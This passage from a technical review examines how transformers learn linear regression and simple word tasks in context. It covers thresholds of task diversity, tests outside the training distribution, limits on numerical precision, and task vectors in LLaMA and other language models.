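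Their measure is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. For ridge regression this gap is zero. For the trained layer, with very long prompts, ample training data and no noise, it is

gap = 1 − M/d for M < d, and 0 for M > d

as a fraction of the output variance. The reason is geometric. The layer multiplies its estimate from the prompt by a matrix fixed in pretraining, and M tasks can teach it this matrix only in the M directions they span. On average, a new task has a fraction 1 − M/d of its squared length outside those directions. Noise makes the gap larger below M = d but doesn't move the transition. With prompts of realistic length, the gap shrinks gradually, in proportion to d/M when M is large. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the transition at the same place when the training tasks are structured, whatever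 tasks the test uses.

In eight dimensions this transition comes at eight tasks, about 1/2,000 of the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. The two thresholds seem to concern different things, although Lu and colleagues present their result as a theory of those experiments. One layer of linear attention cannot compute dMMSE, so once its training tasks cover every direction, it has no better way to exploit the list of tasks, whereas a deep transformer does. Lu and colleagues also trained a small softmax transformer with two attention layers, in 20 to 80 dimensions, and its gap vanished at slightly fewer than d tasks. The eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues still behaved like dMMSE with eight times as many tasks as dimensions. The number of tasks a model needs evidently depends on how well it can memorise them.

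Even a model that cannot run dMMSE can get worse on new tasks during training. In Bai and Huang's one-layer model, test error rose during training when there were few training prompts and fell steadily when there were many. Rising error on new tasks can therefore be ordinary overfitting, so identifying a switch to dMMSE requires comparing the model's predictions with those of dMMSE.

### Training tasks that share a structure

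The number of tasks is a poor measure of variety if the tasks resemble one another. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) study one layer of linear attention trained on tasks that all lie in an r-dimensional subspace. They test it on the training tasks, on new tasks from the same subspace, and on new tasks from the whole space. Their formulas give the following errors for 20 training tasks in 40 dimensions, with 160 noise-free examples in the test prompt and unlimited training data. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

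| Dimension r of the subspace | Training tasks | New tasks, same subspace | New tasks, whole space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The transition now comes where the number of tasks equals r. With r = 10, the layer does as well on new tasks that share the training tasks' structure as on the training tasks themselves, but it has learned to ignore the other 30 directions and fails on tasks that use them. As r decreases, the layer does better on tasks inside the subspace and worse on tasks outside it. A one-layer softmax model showed the same general pattern without a sharp transition.

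Full transformers can fail on new tasks even when the training tasks span the whole weight space. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew training tasks from a cap on a sphere, which contains all weight vectors within some angle of a chosen direction, and tested on tasks near the opposite pole. The transformers generalised only once the cap extended to about 120 degrees, at every dimension tested. A much smaller cap already spans the space, so the theory for linear attention does not predict the need for such a wide one.

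Maleki and colleagues distinguish "retrieval-based" in-context learning, which handles tasks seen in pretraining, from "true" in-context learning of new tasks. They list these problems as open:

- exact error formulas for both kinds beyond the few simplified models that researchers have solved
- how the trade-off between them depends on model size, prompt length, training time and task diversity
- guarantees for the training procedures people actually use
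- extensions to sparse or low-rank regression, classification and sequences such as Markov chains
- how model size, data and task difficulty together determine whether in-context learning appears

The dispute over the threshold falls under the second of these. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes part of the trade-off, but its constants have to be refitted for each setting.

### Telling recall from learning

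A low error on training tasks is compatible with both procedures, so a tester has to vary something that affects them differently.

| What the tester varies | If the model recalls known tasks | If it learns from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks or new tasks | Much higher error on new tasks | About the same error |
| More examples of a new task | Error levels off at that of the closest known task | Error keeps falling |
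| Very short prompts from training tasks | Lower error than ridge regression | No better than ridge regression |
| More training on the same tasks | Predictions approach dMMSE | Predictions approach ridge regression |

Some of the new tasks should lack any structure the training tasks share, because a model that has learned only a subspace can still pass on new tasks from that subspace. The tester should also repeat the test at several points in training, because a single checkpoint could come from before the model starts to memorise. The tests should cover several values of M as well, because a single value can't show how close the model is to the threshold.

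With simulated data, the tester can compute both dMMSE and ridge regression and compare the model's predictions with each. This works best on new tasks, where the two predictors differ most. Someone testing a finished model can still vary the test tasks and the prompt length, but must know the training data to tell which tasks are new.

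## Testing the model outside its training distribution and at high precision

Testing a model on new tasks from the training distribution can reveal whether it has merely memorised its training tasks, but not how accurate it is on other kinds of prompt. OLS does not depend on training. Given enough noise-free examples, it recovers w however the inputs are scaled or arranged, and only rounding limits its accuracy. If a transformer runs OLS, its predictions should therefore stay accurate under a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the pretraining and test prompts.

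### Changes to the inputs, weights and noise

Garg and colleagues tested their transformer for 20-dimensional inputs on several kinds of prompt that almost never occurred in training. The table gives its error after 40 examples, when OLS has no error.

| Test prompts | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.0006 |
| Inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
| Query identical to one of the examples | 0.0005 |
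| Examples all in one orthant, query usually in another | 0.004 |
| Weights 2 times as large | 0.0016 |
| Weights 3 times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs 2 times as large | 0.043 |
| Inputs 3 times as large | 0.58 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |

In the orthant test, all the examples lie in one random orthant, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant, so their coordinates share the same pattern of signs. The query usually lies in a different orthant, so no example is close to it and nearest neighbour does badly. The transformer's error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40, three to seven times its usual error but still low.

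When the inputs come from a ten-dimensional subspace, every input after the tenth is a linear combination of earlier ones. This almost never happens in the first 20 examples of a training prompt. The transformer's error was still 0.036 after ten examples and 0.0014 after 20, so it can handle redundant examples. When the query was perpendicular to all the example inputs, the examples contained no information about its output, and the transformer predicted close to zero, as minimum-norm OLS does.

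Noisy prompts are a more informative test because OLS does badly on some of them. With output noise of variance 1 and n > d + 1 examples, the OLS weights have an expected squared error of d/(n − d − 1). In 20 dimensions, this is 1.05 after 40 examples but 20 after 22 examples, which is as bad as predicting zero. Garg and colleagues' transformer, which was trained without noise, showed the same peak in error near 20 examples and closely matched OLS elsewhere. Ridge regression with the right penalty would have avoided the peak. The transformer's reproduction of this characteristic OLS mistake on unfamiliar prompts is better evidence for OLS than another low error would be.

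### Why scaled and stretched inputs are harder

Tripling the weights or the inputs has the same effect on the outputs, but the transformer's error was about 20 times higher when the inputs were tripled. A likely reason is that tripling the inputs multiplies the eigenvalues of XᵀX by nine, which takes many of them outside the range usual in training, while tripling the weights leaves XᵀX unchanged. An approximate inverse that worked only in that range would fail for the larger inputs but still work for the larger weights.

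Garg and colleagues also tested the transformer on inputs whose variances along 20 random directions were proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Scaled to keep the overall size of the inputs unchanged, these variances run from 12.5 down to 0.03. The transformer matched OLS up to ten examples, but then its error levelled off while the OLS error kept falling to zero. The average error understates this failure because the ten directions with the least variance together contribute only 2.9% of the output variance. A model could ignore all ten and still have an error of 0.029.

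However, the range of eigenvalues can't be the whole explanation. On a long prompt whose inputs all share one sign pattern, XᵀX/n has one eigenvalue of about 13, and the other 19 average 0.36. The transformer did well in this orthant test, but gradient descent with a fixed step size would not have. A step size above 2/13, or about 0.15, makes the error grow in the direction of the large eigenvalue. Even at that limit, 12 steps would leave about half of the error in a typical other direction. The orthant result is therefore evidence against plain gradient descent as well as nearest neighbour.

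### Directions missing from training

In Garg and colleagues' subspace test, the prompts lack directions that were present in training. Hill and colleagues did the reverse. They trained a network of the same size only on inputs from a ten-dimensional subspace, then tested it on that subspace, on the ten perpendicular directions, and on the whole space. The weight vectors had all 20 components throughout. In a companion experiment, they restricted the training weights instead of the inputs.

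Both transformers were accurate inside the training subspace but, unlike OLS, failed outside it. Their error rose gradually as more of each input or weight vector lay outside that subspace. Restricting the training weight vectors to 5 or 15 dimensions led to the same failure, and training three times as long made no appreciable difference.

The simplest explanation would be that the network discards the missing part of each input and runs OLS on the rest. On inputs from the whole space, the discarded part contributes a variance of 10 to the outputs, and it acts as noise when the method fits the other ten weights. After 40 examples, the expected squared error is

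10 + 10 · 10/(40 − 10 − 1) = 13.4

compared with 20 from always predicting zero. Hill and colleagues included this method in their comparison, and its error differed from the transformer's. The network was therefore not simply running OLS on the familiar part of each input.

Hill and colleagues also emphasise that, even inside the training subspace, OLS was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer. This is weaker evidence, because OLS makes almost no error on noise-free data, so any approximate method looks inaccurate by comparison. Their ridge regression baseline was also several orders of magnitude less accurate than OLS.

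The restriction helped on familiar prompts. A network trained on weights from a subspace of dimension q needed only about q examples before its error levelled off, while OLS needs 20 examples regardless of the subspace. The network had evidently learned which weights were likely.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, derive how much the missing directions should cost. They train on Gaussian weight vectors from an r-dimensional subspace and test on weights from a subspace tilted by an angle θ. For one layer of linear attention and very long prompts, the expected squared error is

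r sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the noise variance. The layer in effect projects the true weight vector onto the training subspace, and sin²θ is the share of its squared length that this removes. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the layer does no better than predicting zero.

With enough examples, a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer had the error this formula predicts. That model did behave as if it ignored the missing directions, but this doesn't contradict Hill and colleagues. Their comparison with OLS on part of the input concerned missing input directions, and their prompts had 40 examples, whereas Kwon and colleagues trained on prompts with 150.

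The error can increase far more when the training inputs have only a small variance ε in some directions and the test inputs vary strongly in them. The single layer's learned matrix divides by the training variances, so the error grows as 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, this is a factor of 10,000. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the larger transformer's error also rose sharply under such a shift.

### A spectral signature of familiar prompts

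Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure in the network's activations. For each prompt, they stacked the 41 activation vectors from just before the final readout, one per input, into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. This decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the activations and gives each a singular value, which measures how much of the matrix lies along that direction.

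On familiar prompts, two singular values were much larger than the others, and the corresponding directions were nearly the same for every prompt. Hill and colleagues call this pattern a spectral signature. On unfamiliar prompts, the singular values declined more slowly, and the leading directions changed from prompt to prompt.

To turn the signature into a test, they pooled 20 familiar prompts to get two reference directions. For each new prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between its two leading directions and the reference directions. They fitted a Gaussian to these pairs of similarities on familiar prompts, then counted how many other prompts fell within its 95% region.

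| Network trained on | Prompts from the 10-dimensional subspace | Prompts from the perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| The 10-dimensional subspace | 94% | 19% |
| The whole space | 91% | 93% |

The second network, trained on inputs in all directions, showed the signature for both sets of prompts. The signature therefore reflects the network's training inputs rather than some property of the subspace.

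The two directions also matter for the prediction, which the network computes as the dot product of the activation and a readout vector. They accounted for 90% of the readout vector's squared length on familiar prompts and 35% on unfamiliar ones. For the network trained on the whole space, keeping only these two directions changed the predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.09. That is small compared with an output variance of 20, but Garg and colleagues' similar model had a squared error of only about 0.012 after 40 examples, so the other directions probably still matter for accuracy.

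Prompts with a weaker signature tended to have a higher error. The signature could therefore help detect unfamiliar prompts without knowing the right answers, though it would miss about one in five. It provides little evidence about the algorithm, because it describes only the network's final activations, and its correlation with the error cannot be used to identify what went wrong in earlier layers.

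### Where accuracy stops improving

An error of 0.0006 is small enough for most statistical purposes, but scientific computing often needs much greater accuracy. Liu and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which have a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷, so the lowest mean squared error they could expect was around 10⁻¹⁴. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free problems with 20 examples in five dimensions.

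At first, the model's error fell faster per layer than gradient descent's did per step. But 64 layers did hardly better than 32, and the error stalled at about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent run to convergence was almost a million times more accurate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers are not learning standard numerical algorithms. An iterative method normally reduces its error by about the same factor at each step, so doubling the number of steps should square the improvement. However, the same plateau would appear if a network ran an iterative method with inaccurate arithmetic. Suppose each step shrinks the existing error to a fraction ρ of its size and adds a new error of size e. However many steps follow, the total settles at about

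e/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8 and e = 0.00002, the error settles at 0.0001, a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸. The plateau alone is therefore evidence against an exact implementation, but not against an inexact one.

Another of their experiments suggests that such inaccuracies could come from multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method use many times. Two-layer transformers learned to copy entries between tokens and to apply a linear map with an error of about 10⁻⁸. At multiplying pairs of entries, even eight-layer transformers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶, and adding attention heads or making the network wider helped little.

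A single softmax head cannot square a number exactly for all inputs, because its output is a weighted average of values that are linear functions of the tokens. This output can grow at most in proportion to the largest token, while the square of a number grows faster. The head can still approximate a square over a limited range, and later layers can improve the approximation.

Liu and colleagues therefore turned to polynomial architectures, which can multiply exactly. Two examples are linear attention and BaseConv, which multiplies two linear transformations of its input entry by entry. With weights set by hand to perform gradient descent, a deep BaseConv network reached an error of about 10⁻¹³. But when they trained BaseConv on whole least-squares problems, it did as badly as the standard transformers. So replacing softmax is not enough, because training also has to find sufficiently precise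 weights.

Liu and colleagues made more progress by training three-layer networks to output a single gradient. The main obstacle was the randomness of the training batches. Near the optimum, the training gradients from different batches pointed in such different directions that they obscured the useful signal. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate when the batch gradients disagreed, lowered it when they agreed, and averaged the updates over time. With this method, both BaseConv and linear attention learned to compute the gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³. An external program then applied the trained network repeatedly and solved whole problems with an error of about 10⁻¹². Networks trained to output the result of four steps at once reached an error of 10⁻¹⁰.

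### Weights ten times as large

Liu and colleagues also changed the scale of the problems. They trained a 12-layer transformer on input matrices X with singular values between 1 and 5, then tested it on inputs from the same distribution but with true weights, and therefore outputs, ten times as large. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, whereas that of OLS or gradient descent from zero should rise by a factor of only 100, because their predictions are proportional to the outputs.

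Garg and colleagues' results already showed the start of this trend, as the error rose from 0.0016 with doubled weights to 0.028 with tripled ones. Scaling the weights is also a more informative test than scaling the inputs. Failure on larger weights is incompatible with gradient descent with a fixed step size, whereas failure on larger inputs is compatible with it, because the algorithm can diverge when the inputs grow.

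With GPT-2's architecture, some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Layer normalisation rescales the final activation, a vector h of 256 numbers, so that their squares average 1 and the vector has length 16. The prediction is then f·h + b, where f and b are fixed after training and include the learned factors of the normalisation. Therefore

|prediction| ≤ 16‖f‖ + |b|

A linear function has no such limit, so every trained network of this type must fail when the correct output is large enough. Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher similarly attribute the boundary values they find in trained transformers to normalisation and softmax. A given network may start to fail far below its maximum output, and the inequality does not determine where.

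BaseConv performed much better than the transformer on the larger weights when an external program applied it step by step. Linear attention did almost as badly as the transformer, although it had learned the gradient to the same high precision on problems like those in training. Even very high precision on training prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on other prompts.

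### Adversarial prompts

Altering the examples in a prompt can help test whether a model implements OLS, if we check whether the same alterations fool both. The model's vulnerability alone is not evidence against OLS, because an adversary who can alter the examples can force a wrong answer from OLS too. For example, in the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1 with the query (0, 1), an adversary might change the second input to (1, a). OLS then predicts −1/a, and one step of gradient descent with η = 1 predicts a/2. To force the answer 3, the adversary needs a = −1/3 against OLS and a = 6 against gradient descent. With either attack, the other method predicts about −0.17.

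Anwar and colleagues found that transformers and OLS respond differently to altered inputs, so the two compute different functions on at least some prompts. But an optimiser chose the alterations, and it searches for the prompts on which a small inaccuracy matters most. The transformer could therefore be using either an approximate version of OLS or an unrelated method.

### What the failures count against

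These failures refute the claim that the trained transformers run OLS on any input. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a transformer has learned an estimator suited to its training distribution. If the weight vectors of all the training tasks lie in one subspace, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives no weight to the other directions and fails on tasks that use them. A transformer that also fails on those tasks may have learned the right method for its training data.

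This reply also applies when the noise changes. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on noisy outputs and tested it without noise. It performed about as well as ridge regression and worse than OLS and a transformer trained without noise, as would a Bayesian predictor that expected noise.

| Change from noise-free training, unless stated | Would the Bayes-optimal predictor also fail? | Reason |
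|---|---|---|
| Weights in directions absent from training | Yes | Its prior rules them out |
| Noise added in testing | Yes | It applies no penalty |
| Noise removed after noisy training | Yes, on short prompts especially | It still applies a penalty |
| Inputs in directions absent from training | Depends on the prior | Training provides no information about the weights in those directions |
| Inputs scaled or stretched | No | It computes the inverse from the prompt |
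| Weights ten times as large | No | Enough noise-free examples determine w |

For missing input directions, the reply works only with an extra assumption. Hill and colleagues drew the weights from all 20 dimensions, and a Bayesian who knew that would run OLS successfully on the whole space. But the weights in the missing directions never affected a training output, so a prior that sets them to zero fits the training data equally well. If the transformer had learned that zero-weight prior exactly, it would have matched OLS on the familiar part of each input, but it did not.

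The reply does not cover the failures with scaled inputs, stretched inputs or larger weights. A Gaussian prior makes very large weights improbable but doesn't rule them out, and noise-free examples soon outweigh the prior. More plausibly, the network only approximates the Bayes-optimal computation, and training made the approximation accurate only for the sizes and shapes of input it encountered. If so, the network could still be running an iterative procedure, but not one that works equally well at every scale.

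### Whether broader training removes the failures

Kwon and colleagues trained models on tasks whose weight vectors each came from one of two perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces, never from a combination of both. With long enough prompts, both linear attention and the GPT-2-style model were still accurate on weight vectors at every angle between the subspaces. For linear attention, Kwon and colleagues prove that about 210 noise-free examples are enough to bring the squared error below 0.25, compared with 5 for always predicting zero.

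An exact Bayesian predictor for these training tasks would fail here. Suppose every training task is either (a, 0) or (0, b), and the new task is (1, 1). The Bayesian prediction must use one of the two types or average over them, so it can never match (1, 1). The trained models apparently learned which directions occur but not that they never occur together. The pattern also held for nonlinear functions. A model trained on multiples of each of three cosines could predict sums of them, while one trained on only one cosine could not.

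Transformers also beat the Bayesian predictor in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. Once the cap of training tasks extended to about 120 degrees from its centre, the transformers also handled tasks in the opposite direction. The closest training task is then 60 degrees from that direction, and using it would give a squared error of 1, the same as predicting zero, but the transformers' error was far lower. The threshold was about the same in three and ten dimensions, although this cap contains 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the threshold evidently depends on the cap's angle rather than the share of tasks left out. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

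More varied inputs also help, though the evidence is weaker. When the same study restricted the inputs, rather than the weights, to a cap, the transformers began to generalise at around 105 degrees, but the results were much noisier. Its authors suggest that failures under input shifts in other work may come from too little variety in training. They expect perpendicular tasks, such as those of Hill and colleagues, to be especially hard because they have no similarity to the training tasks, as measured by the dot product.

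A small adjustment after training may be enough for a model to handle a subspace missing from its training data. Kwon and colleagues prove that a single layer of linear attention, trained on task weights from an r-dimensional subspace, can handle r further directions if a rank-r matrix is added to its key-query weights. Such a matrix, trained by gradient descent on tasks from the larger space, learned the predicted directions.

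Hill and colleagues tried the same remedy for scale, training a transformer on prompts with inputs at one, two or three times the standard size and testing it at scales from a half to ten. Its error grew substantially less outside the standard scale than that of a transformer trained on a single scale. Such training can extend the range in which predictions are accurate, but normalisation still limits the output.

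## Separating learning from rule application in language models

When a language model translates words or names capitals, researchers have no regression formula to compare it with, but they can still ask whether it first extracts a rule from the examples and then applies it to the query. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tests this on ordinary pretrained models.

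### Two steps that a transformer could mix

Let T([S, x]) be the model's output for the query x after the prompt examples S. The hypothesis is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The learning algorithm A computes a vector θ, called the task vector, from the examples alone. The function f then computes the answer from θ and the query x alone. Each θ defines one function of x, and these functions together form the hypothesis class. In linear regression, θ could be the fitted weight vector, and f could compute its dot product with x.

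A transformer's architecture does not separate learning a rule from applying it. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model produces its answer at the last arrow, where attention can read both Corn and the examples in every layer. Early layers could tailor their summary of the examples to Corn, and late layers could reread the examples instead of using the summary. A model that ran nearest neighbour would mix the two steps, since it has to compare the query with each example.

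The equation is testable because Hendel and colleagues require θ to be a single activation, taken at one token after one layer (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B). Without this requirement, A could simply pass on the whole list of examples, and the equation would be trivially true.

A method can satisfy the equation and still fail this test. For one gradient step, θ could be the sum Σ_i y_i x_i, but the linear attention layer that carries out the step never stores this sum in a token. The layer's activation for a different query would contain only the answer for that query.

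### Moving the summary into another prompt

The procedure removes each unwanted dependence in turn:

1. Run the examples with a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Take the activation of the last arrow after layer L as θ. It cannot depend on Corn, which was not in the prompt.
3. Run "Corn →" without any examples, and overwrite the arrow's activation after layer L with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. They can read Corn but have no examples to consult.

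Hendel and colleagues chose the layer L by its accuracy on held-out data, and in all their models the best layer was an intermediate one. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

They tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. The task vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt, whereas without examples or vector they reached only 10–20%. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

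| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

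On some tasks, the task vector performed much worse than the averages suggest. Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with an accuracy of 0.76 when it had examples, but only 0.26 with the task vector. From Spanish to English, its accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.76.

The vectors depended little on the particular examples. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query, and the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. They also used the model's output layer to convert some vectors into words. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the top words included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. The list for Pythia 12B contained only word fragments and common words such as "in" and "and", so this method works only for some models.

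### Inserting a vector that contradicts the examples

In step 4 the late layers have to use θ, because they have no other information about the task. In a normal run they could also use the examples. To test which they use, Hendel and colleagues put examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. With examples of "present to past" and the vector for "present to gerund", the model produced the gerund with an accuracy of 0.95. With examples of choosing the last item of a list and the vector for choosing the first, its accuracy on the vector's task was 0.78. With next-letter examples and the uppercase vector, it was 0.77.

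The late layers thus rely mainly on the arrow's activation even when they could read the examples. The two lower figures may still reflect some direct reading, since Hendel and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining answers followed the examples. They attribute the errors partly to the general loss of accuracy from inserting a vector.

They acknowledge that they tested only simple tasks with single-token answers, and that their account would not cover a task that needs a more elaborate description than one vector. They also acknowledge that the experiments do not explain how the transformer forms θ or uses it.

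### Whether one vector is enough

Low accuracy with the extracted vector could mean that f can't perform the task from any single vector, or that A doesn't produce the right one. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, separated these possibilities by skipping A. They froze the language model and trained a vector by gradient descent on labelled queries, so that adding it to the last token's activation produced the right answers.

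On seven datasets, four of which require classifying sentences, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 37.8% with the extracted vector at layer 16, the middle layer. With the trained vector it had 83.5%, slightly more than with eight examples in the prompt. So f can perform these tasks from one vector, and the low accuracy comes from the vector that the examples produce. The gap would probably be smaller if the layer were chosen separately for each task, because extracted vectors are sensitive to that choice. The trained vector's accuracy is also not evidence about A, because that vector came from gradient descent over many labelled queries, not from a forward pass over a few examples.

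The same experiments give a partial account of how f works. The inserted vector acts mostly through the value and output matrices of later attention heads, and the remaining layers transform it almost linearly, despite their nonlinear steps. They rotate a vector inserted early towards directions that raise the scores of words relevant to the task, but mostly rescale one inserted late. If the linear effect were the same for every query, it would raise the scores of all capitals alike, so the preference for Paris would have to come from the activations for "France".

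Some tasks seem to need more than the vector at the final token. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on 3,096 tasks built from a set of instructions. The vector worked well for translating a sentence into French or assigning a headline to "sports". But when the model had to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", it only repeated the items when given the vector, while it labelled each one correctly when given examples in the prompt.

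They suspected that such tasks consist of several subtasks, and tested this by having the model turn descriptions of cars into a structured record with a colour, a city and a model name. Over 100 prompts, inserting the usual vector before the answer changed the average probability of the right word at each of six points in the record by at most 0.01. They then took activations from the same six points in an example's record and inserted each one at the corresponding point in the new record. The six probabilities rose to between 0.42 and 0.93. For field names such as "city", the inserted activation may simply carry the next word, which is the same in every record. That can't explain the colours, because the example's car was green and the model still answered "red" for a red car.

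Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found the same pattern in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. When a task consisted of different subtasks, the vector before the answer covered only the first subtask, and information that could start the later ones appeared at the commas between the answers. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, found a related result for instructions. They steered models more accurately by inserting the contributions of attention heads separately than by summing them into one vector.

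The decomposition still works for such tasks if θ can contain several vectors. But the more activations θ can contain, the closer A comes to passing on the examples unprocessed, so the equation holding becomes less informative.

### When the vector is available

Li, Campbell and colleagues also repeated the insertion with other tokens that every prompt shared, such as the "Q" before each question and the line break before "A". On most of the 14 simple tasks, activations from these tokens restored almost no accuracy, yet a linear classifier could identify the prompt's task from nearly all of them. An activation can therefore identify the task without enabling the model to perform it, so the clusters that Hendel and colleagues found are weak evidence on their own.

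The vectors at the token before the answer improved as the number of examples rose to 32, roughly in step with the accuracy of the full prompt. So A accumulates evidence across examples and does not just copy the last one. The exceptions were two tasks that required counting how many of three words named a colour or a fruit. On these tasks, the models learned from additional examples, but the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking intermediate results, which the model may not condense into one activation.

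*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tracks both steps through the pretraining of the language model OLMo-7B. As the model's activations for different tasks became easier to tell apart, it also became better at using them. The quality of this encoding predicted accuracy in other models too, and training the early layers further could help more than doing the same to the late ones. This fits with A occupying the early layers and f the late ones.

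### Task vectors in regression models

One would expect task vectors to be clearest in linear regression, where a short θ is known to suffice. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on six-dimensional linear functions and looked for a task vector at the output tokens. They found one after the second layer of a three-layer model. When they inserted it into a prompt with only a query, the model's squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without information about the task. The model did somewhat better with the full prompt.

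The task vector became weaker in deeper models. With eight layers, the inserted activation was almost useless, although the models still learned well from their prompts. A model can therefore learn accurately in context without storing a compact summary of the task in any single place. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the deeper models approximate the least-squares answer directly for each query. The layer-by-layer gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues constructed would also produce no task vector.

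The prompt format also mattered, as no task vector emerged when the researchers put a separator between each input and its output, like the arrow in the word tasks. They suspect that language models collect information at the arrow because its meaning is familiar from text, whereas the separator in their own models was only a blank.

Training can also force a vector to form. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the loss, the error on a query whose prompt contains no examples, only the activation taken from a chosen layer of a run with examples:

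loss = error with the examples + error with only the inserted vector

With this term, the vectors of the eight-layer models worked nearly as well as full prompts, unless the chosen layer was one of the first. Accuracy with examples stayed about the same overall but improved on some unfamiliar prompts. The gain was slight for quadratic functions after training on linear ones, and larger when the rule changed partway through a prompt. The result shows that a model can separate A and f and still do regression accurately, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this separation.

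### The vector as one representative example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a specific form for A. They conjecture that the task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones:

x_tv = Σ_i β_i x_i and y_tv = Σ_i β_i y_i

Their theory concerns linear attention trained on prompts in which a blank token stands for the arrow. Among weights of a restricted form, they find solutions that collect such sums at the blank tokens and have a loss gradient arbitrarily close to zero. The sums do not make these models more accurate, but they become useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because they then act as backup copies of the examples. In that case, the best weights β decrease from the latest example to the earliest. Dong and colleagues changed one example at a time in a language model's prompt,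 and the task vector shifted in a similar pattern. The final arrow also drew on all the example outputs just before the layer where inserting the task vector worked best.

The conjecture makes a prediction about what task vectors cannot do. One gradient step from zero on a single example gives the matrix

W = y_tv x_tvᵀ

up to a factor. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of y_tv. Suppose it must map x to y and also y back to x. Then x and y are both multiples of y_tv, so x = cy for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives y = cx = c²y, and c must be 1 or −1. The vector should therefore fail on tasks that run in both directions, except for copying, where y = x, and perhaps antonyms, if opposites behave like y = −x.

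Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 7B with ten examples per prompt. In the two-way version of the uppercase task, for example, the model has to answer "a" with "A" and "B" with "b".

| Task | One way, task vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present to gerund | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
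| English to French | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Copying still worked with the vector, which scored 0.98, and antonyms largely did, at 0.73 compared with 0.83 for the examples. The uppercase task shows the difference most clearly, because the model solves it perfectly from examples, while the vector produces the right letter but doesn't determine whether it is uppercase. The translation result is weaker evidence because the examples themselves lose much of their effect on that task.

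Taken literally, however, the rank-one argument also implies that the vector couldn't map a to A and b to B, because the outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie along one direction. Yet the vector scored 0.91 on that task. The model must already be able to change the case of each letter, and the vector triggers this ability. A simpler explanation for the failure on two-way tasks is that a single example such as "a → A" does not show what to do with a capital letter.

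In LLaMA 13B, the task vector gave higher accuracy than one real example in the prompt on grammatical tasks (85% against 56%) and translation (74% against 58%), and about the same accuracy on factual knowledge. The 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the vectors as "representative demonstrations", which fits these results better than describing them as random examples. Inserting a separate vector at every arrow of a prompt with four examples raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%, so a shortage of vectors explains only a little of the difficulty with these tasks.

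If the conjecture holds, it limits what A can learn. With equal weights, the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1 gives the same sums as (1, 0) → 1, (1, 1) → 2, although OLS answers the query (0, 1) with −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Unequal weights would separate these two prompts, but two sums still preserve little information about which input belongs to which output. That information hardly matters for countries and capitals, because the kinds of word on each side are enough to identify the task.

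### Concept subspaces

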